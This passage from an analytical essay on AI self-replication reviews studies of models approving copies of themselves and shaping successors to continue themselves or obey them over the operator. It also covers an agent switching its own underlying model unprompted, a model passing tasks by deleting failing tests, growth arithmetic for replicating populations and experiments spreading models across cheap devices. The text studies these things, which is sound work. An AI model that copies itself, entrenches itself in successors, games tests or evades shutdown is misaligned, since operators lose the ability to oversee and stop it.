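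The copying result matters most for self-replication. The models considered a proposal to create a complete copy in an environment that already had a system able to do the work there, while the original continued. The untrained models approved in 15 percent of responses, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the four kinds of variant whose "self" can exist in several places at once. The process variants, which serve as the control, had just as much training, but a copy of a process isn't the same process. They approved in only 24 percent of responses.

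Almost all of the 15 percent comes from Gemma, whose approval rate fell from 69 percent before training to between 3 and 12 percent after it was trained as one of those four kinds of variant. In the other four models, the average rose from 1.5 percent to between 49 and 64 percent, a larger increase than the headline figures suggest. The untrained gpt-oss also refused to decide in 28 of 32 responses, which counted as not approving, so part of its rise may be because training made it more willing to answer.

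The variants also became more willing to approve copying an unrelated deployment, which the untrained models never did. Some of the increase in their willingness to copy themselves therefore reflects a general tolerance for copying. The rest reflects a preference for copying themselves over something else, and was 20 to 27 points in the four kinds of variant and 11 points in the process variants.

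In Omohundro's theory, agents copy themselves because copies help them achieve something, but here the copy has no work to do. The goal variants were trained to see themselves as their objective but were never given a specific one, so it would be odd to credit them with a plan to make a goal less likely to disappear by having a copy hold it too.

Self-description is the better explanation. *What happens when a model thinks it is AGI*, an online essay, argues that what a model comes to believe in training about itself, or about AIs in general, can shape its behaviour in ways the training did not target. It builds on work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then also expressed sadness about shutdown, a wish for memory and opposition to monitoring. Something similar may happen with copies. Human writing is full of people who want to go on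 existing, and a model that has learned what its own end would be may simply answer as they would.

All of these are stated choices in hypothetical scenarios. Each model answered a single message, with no tools or access to its own weights, and its answer had no consequences. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, another online essay, distinguishes a model's ability to explain what an action would lead to from whether that knowledge affects what it does at the time. Similarly, what a model says about copying could differ from what it would do if it were able to make a copy. Hao and Ho also trained each variant only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary if they repeated the training.

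### Choosing what a successor will be

Hao and Ho then put the models in charge of a successor. In the first of three scenarios, the model has nearly finished building a more capable successor that does not yet have a goal, preferences or an idea of itself. The model can train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator.

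The untrained models left the successor to the operator in 96 percent of responses. The family, goal and preference variants did so in only 41 to 46 percent, and made the successor their own continuation in 43 to 48 percent. The weights and process variants were much closer to the untrained models, leaving the successor to the operator in 85 and 86 percent of responses. That fits their training, because a newly trained model can't have the same weights or be the same process.

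In the scenario, the operator asks for a successor and leaves its configuration to the model, so the paper overstates when it describes choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction. A successor that sees itself as a continuation doesn't have to disobey anyone. The second option is the one that clearly puts the model above the operator. The three kinds of variant chose it in 8 to 17 percent of responses, and the untrained models never did. This effect is smaller but more worrying.

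In the second scenario, the model can give one idea of "I" a larger share of the successor's training examples. Each of the five kinds of variant chose its own idea in 67 to 88 percent of responses. The process variants did so 69 percent of the time, and a wish to live on in the successor can't explain that, because no successor could continue their process. The variants may have picked the description that their own training had made familiar.

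In the third scenario, the model chooses between a successor that shares its goal, preferences or family and one that does not. When asked about preferences, the untrained models kept their own in about 97 percent of responses. Hao and Ho also asked the same models to configure the successor of an unrelated deployment, and they kept that deployment's preferences about 97 percent of the time too. Taken alone, the result for their own successors would look like the study's strongest evidence for goal preservation. In the goal variants, the three models that took both versions kept the existing goal 97 percent of the time for their own successor and 93 percent for the unrelated one.

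So the models seem to carry over the old settings to a replacement unless there is a reason not to, as a technician would. This doesn't show that a model cares whose goal it is passing on. The result would still matter if such a model really built its successor, because a bad goal would carry over as easily as a good one.

### Agents that trained their own leader

A less formal test came from the AI Village, an online project in which AI agents from several companies work together in public. In 2026 the organisers asked a group of agents, including GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, to train an open-weight model to be their leader. The agents could write the training examples and run the training, so they were acting and not just answering a question.

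The agents did not act as if they had a lasting goal. An agent with such a goal would want the leader to share it, and by Salib's argument might hesitate to give power to anything it couldn't align. These agents settled on a leader that would mostly hand out tasks, and chose a model so small that it could barely send a message once it was running. Their largest set of training examples had 89 entries. After the organisers told them to use the most capable model available, they trained a second Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples, which they had made by prompting the existing Kimi to write in the style they wanted.

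The new leader then directed the others for 20 hours over five days while they built a dashboard of statistics about the project. They could have voted the leader out at any time but never did.

The agents' concern with speed and cost suggests that they chose a tiny model because they were doing the least that the request seemed to require. The choice could also be read as caution, since a weak leader is a safe one. This was a single run with a fairly playful task, so it is weak evidence of what agents would do with a successor that mattered. It does show that agents can train another agent and accept its orders without any visible attempt to pass on their own values.

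### Changing the model underneath

An agent can also produce a successor without training a model. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported in September that the testing lab Irregular had seen an agent change its own underlying model. The prompt and harness can stay the same after such a switch, but the weights differ, so the result is a successor and not a copy.

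If an agent switches because another model would do the job better, this resembles Omohundro's drive to self-improvement. It also fits the theory of goal preservation if the agent first checks how the new model would behave, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would. An agent that looked only at price or speed would be closer to their ignorant agent. An agent might also switch for more ordinary reasons, such as getting an error from one model and finding another in a settings file. It might then treat the switch as a routine repair, without thinking that it was replacing part of itself.

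The reason models differ may matter less to an operator than the fact that they do. An operator who has tested an agent with one model has learned rather little about how the same agent will behave with another.

### Reasoning about future models

The behaviour closest to the theory concerns training. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes act with future checkpoints (later saved versions of the model) in mind, and in some cases describe these as future versions of themselves.

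Such reasoning makes sense because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Suppose a model in training can pass a programming task by deleting the tests it fails. If this earns the reward, later versions will be more likely to cheat. A model that understands this and wants later versions to be honest has a reason to solve the task properly, even if that earns less reward now. Such a model is choosing between possible successors, although nobody has asked it to build one.

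This is much like the realistic agent's reasoning, since the model foresees how it will change and judges the change by its current goal. That is reassuring if the model wants later versions to be honest, which its developers presumably want too, but the same reasoning would preserve a bad goal just as well.

Imitation could still explain some of this. People have written a great deal about AIs that behave strategically in training, and a model trained on that writing could produce the same reasoning without having a lasting goal. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always determine its actions. One test would be to run the same tasks while credibly telling the model that the results won't be used for training. If its actions changed along with its reasoning, a goal-based explanation would become much more plausible.

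## What the theory and the measurements imply for self-replication

A good reason to make one more agent doesn't by itself lead to a growing population. Each new agent must also have a reason to make another, know how to do it, and have the machines and money it needs.

In the earlier example, an agent with a single task had reason to make two copies but not a third. The copies share its goal, so if they know that three agents are already at work, they won't make a fourth. But a copy that doesn't know about the others might think it is alone and make two more. If every copy makes this mistake, the three agents become seven and then fifteen, although none of them wants that many.

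If an agent has an open-ended goal, like the chess robot's, each copy has much the same reason to make more copies as the original had, but a copy that values only its own reward may have no reason to do so.

### The growth condition

A population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy during its lifetime:

attempts per copy × chance that an attempt succeeds > 1

The number of attempts depends mostly on whether copies have a reason to replicate, and the chance of success depends on their ability and their surroundings. The population can't grow if copies never try to replicate, however capable they are, or if every attempt fails.

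A fairly small improvement in ability can turn a population of copies that dies out into one that grows. Suppose each copy makes four attempts to copy itself and then stops running. If 20 percent of attempts succeed, each copy leaves 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 copies on average, and a population of 100 shrinks to about 11 after ten generations. If 30 percent succeed, each copy leaves 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average, and the population grows to about 620 in the same time.

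These are averages, and a line that starts with one copy can easily die out by chance. Even at a success rate of 0.3, the first copy has a 24 percent chance of failing all four times, and the line eventually dies out about 60 percent of the time. If ten copies start separately, the chance that all ten lines die out is below 1 percent.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) modelled a population in which each agent makes eight requests to start another agent, and some of those requests are approved. The population never reached 100,000 when each agent started an average of 0.9 others, but it did in 21 percent of runs when the average was 1.1. Refusing most requests is therefore not enough to stop the growth if more than one in eight is still approved. A fixed limit on the total number of agents does stop it, however many requests are approved.

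### Running costs, shutdown and crowding

The simple calculation assumes that every copy can make all its attempts and that there are always free machines. The table shows what happens to the growing population when these assumptions fail.

| Case | Attempts per copy | Chance of success | New copies per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | Grows |
| Copies spend half their time earning money to run | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Dies out |
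| 5% chance of shutdown before each attempt | 3.52 | 0.30 | 1.06 | Grows slowly |
| 10% chance of shutdown before each attempt | 3.10 | 0.30 | 0.93 | Dies out |
| Other copies occupy a third of suitable machines | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Shrinks |

In this example, growth stops if each copy has slightly more than a 7 percent chance of being shut down before each attempt, so people don't have to find every copy. Crowding also stops growth. If success becomes less likely in proportion to the share of machines already taken, the population levels off when it occupies only a sixth of them.

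Cooperation could have the opposite effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that work together to add members to their group. In their model, the group grows if

κp(N) > μ

where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds per existing member, and μ is the share of members lost in the meantime. If the agents worked separately, the chance of success would be the same for a group of any size, so the group's size wouldn't affect whether it grew. But if larger groups are more likely to succeed, there can be a critical size above which a group grows and below which it declines. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

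In one example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time but need a 20 percent success rate to keep up with their losses. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent of its previous value, yet a group of more than about 463 would grow. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see them decline and miss that a larger group could grow.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that machines never become scarce and that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one. A large group is probably easier to notice, and if losses rise quickly enough with size, there is no critical size. Crawley and Tanaka describe the model as a framework for discussion and don't claim to know whether any existing population is near such a threshold. But they make a good case for testing larger groups. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a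 mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks include no group larger than 16.

### What current systems can do

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) tests four abilities that replication requires: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The five leading models tested did well on many tasks but weren't yet a credible threat.

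Tests of separate abilities are better at showing that a system can't replicate than at showing that it can. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but that passing them all doesn't guarantee it can. For example, a model that completes each of four stages 80 percent of the time would complete all four only about 41 percent of the time, if the stages are independent.

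Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave each of 32 AI systems ten trials to create a separate, running copy of itself on a device it had access to. A trial counted as a success only if the copied model and its agent software were both running and answered requests. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. Larger models generally succeeded more often, from 10 percent of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

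The setting made the task easier. Everything ran in containers (lightweight virtual machines) on a physical server that the researchers controlled. They also mostly chose models with downloadable weights, because an agent that calls a model on a company's servers can't copy the model. Pan and colleagues report some copying without explicit instructions, though a system can copy itself simply because doing so helps with its task. The models all date from 2024 or January 2025, so we can infer little from them about the limits of current systems.

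In 2026, Air and colleagues found success rates of 6 to 81 percent in their tests of replication, and a successful replica could repeat the process. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, but it was installing a Qwen model, not its own weights. The next generation would have had Qwen's abilities, so the 81 percent figure doesn't predict how fast the population would grow. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which installed its own kind of model, succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, depending on the test. For the population to grow, each copy would need to make at least 6 attempts at the highest of those rates and 17 at the lowest.

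### Anthropic's October 2026 study

A very large model needs expensive hardware, which makes its copies fairly easy to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic therefore studied whether smaller models could replicate on cheap devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

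GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded in a simplified test of the whole process. GLM-5.2 is a larger model whose weights anyone can download. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started the process on one of them. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four out of five trials.

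Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match this ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect people would struggle to stop a replicator spread across cheap devices, since no single switch would turn off every copy. But the replicator might spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days.

One obstacle is that cheap hardware is slow. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes nearly half an hour. But even slow growth can produce many copies. If the population doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million in two months. People could stop this growth, however, by removing slightly more than a fifth of the copies each day.

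The tests left out several difficulties. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the simulated devices didn't require a login, so Zhou and Freeman regard the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

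The separate server is the most important simplification. GLM-5.2 can't have been the model that ended up on the devices, and the process would have stopped without the server. The server was therefore a central off switch, which Zhou and Freeman expect a real replicator to lack. The test is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out the steps, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of self-replication, under which each copy must be able to continue alone.

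Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, went further and said that the study showed no self-replication at all. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that "The experiment was engineered to succeed". He is right that the study provides no evidence about whether a model would want to spread. But researchers testing an ability usually tell the system what to do, and somebody who released a replicator could give it the same instructions. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, while the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called the study a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

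### Replication without a motive

Much of the theory is about whether an agent's goal would give it a reason to copy itself. But a model that follows instructions will try to replicate if someone tells it to, just as a computer worm spreads because a programmer wrote it that way. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from 2026, mentions a project called Automaton, whose creator wants to make self-replicating agents and release them.

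People can also maintain a population that would otherwise die out. If each copy leaves only 0.8 copies on average, but people release ten new ones every generation, the population settles at about 50.

Selection is another route to self-replication. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents never copy themselves, and the other ten each leave an average of 1.2 copies per generation. Even if the 990 keep running indefinitely, the copiers outnumber them after 26 generations. This doesn't require any agent to value copies or survival, since the copying might have begun with a badly worded instruction or a bug.

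Even the first replicator can appear by accident. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), researchers filled a grid with random programs that could interact and overwrite each other. The system changed programs at random but never copied them. Self-replicating programs still appeared and took over, because they overwrote any program that couldn't replicate, even one that performed tasks well. These programs are far simpler than AI agents, and they already had a place to run on the grid. The experiment shows that replication doesn't need a motive, but not that it is likely to start by accident on real computers.

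*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) also found selection among language-model agents. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for money. They used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' software replaced it with a new one whose prompt was rewritten from a successful agent's. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules.

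In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for every token, they wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell to 10 percent. That market didn't reward wrong answers, but shorter answers were less often right. In a third version, the software removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. Although that rise wasn't statistically significant, rewriting the prompts may explain part of the improvement in the first market, but it can't explain the fall in the second.

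This experiment is evidence of selection but not of self-replication, because the agents did not copy themselves. But the same process could favour prompts that happen to make agents start extra instances, if those instances survive and pass the prompts on.

Hintze points out that selection requires differences between copies. Copying a weight file takes little computation but is exact, so a line of such copies can't evolve. Training each new model allows variation but takes far more computation. In Hintze's test with one of the smallest pre-trained language models, training a child model took billions of tokens and days of computing time, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

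This limits how weights can evolve, but the market experiment shows that agents can evolve through their prompts while the weights stay the same. Notes can also carry information between generations. Nolan reports that when small models in the Anthropic study left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

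Biology may be a poor guide to where AI self-replication would lead. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes that an advanced AI could design a descendant that differs almost completely from it in a single generation. Natural selection in organisms usually works on much smaller changes.

### Agents that spread as text files

An agent may not need to move any weights to replicate. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, set each agent apart by describing its personality and instructions. The software is public, and the agent can call a model that runs on a company's servers.

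In the essay's harmless example, a user asks an agent to copy itself while she sleeps. The agent rents a server with her account, installs the software, copies its files and starts the new instance. There are now two agents with the same personality, and the new one is a copy if both call the same model.

The files are tiny compared with the weights of a large model, which can take up a terabyte. An agent can also change its own files easily, so lines of such agents would vary from the start. According to the essay, this kind of replication is therefore likely to appear sooner than the kind that moves weights, and selection is likely to play a larger part in it.

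But these agents need a server, a model and usually some money, and the companies that provide these can cut them off. The essay reports that many attempts to have agents earn their own money fail. An agent that costs $5 a day to run and earns $4 can't keep running, let alone pay for a copy, unless somebody else makes up the difference. Better models with downloadable weights would reduce the dependence on AI companies, but the agent would then have to find a machine powerful enough to run one.

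The essay describes these agents as less dangerous than a rogue model with its own weights and compares them to computer viruses. But viruses can persist. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

### Copies, successors and helpers compared

These results suggest different verdicts for the three kinds of agent:

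| New agent | Reason to make it | Trust | Ability | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Strong if the goal is about the world and the work can be divided | High for its goal, but it shares its maker's blind spots | Shown in prepared tests | A machine that can run the model |
| Improved successor | Strong if the maker's own ability is what limits it | Low if retraining could change its goal | Partial, with people still choosing most goals | Large for a new model, small for better tools |
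| Helper | Strong for work that splits into small parts | Usually high if its task is narrow | Routine in today's coding tools | Small, and usually supplied by the operator |

Helpers are the easiest to make but add least to the risk of self-replication. Crawley and Tanaka count a main agent and its internal helpers as one member of the population if they act as one system. By that standard, an agent with fifty such helpers hasn't replicated. This changes if the helpers can start independent agents, an ability many helpers don't need.

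Successors could matter more for replication than you would expect from their cost, because they can change the success rate. Suppose each copy makes four attempts to replicate and 20 percent of attempts succeed, but each generation raises this rate by two percentage points. A population of 100 shrinks to 80, then 70, then 68. The success rate is then 26 percent, so each agent leaves an average of 1.04 successors and the population starts to grow.
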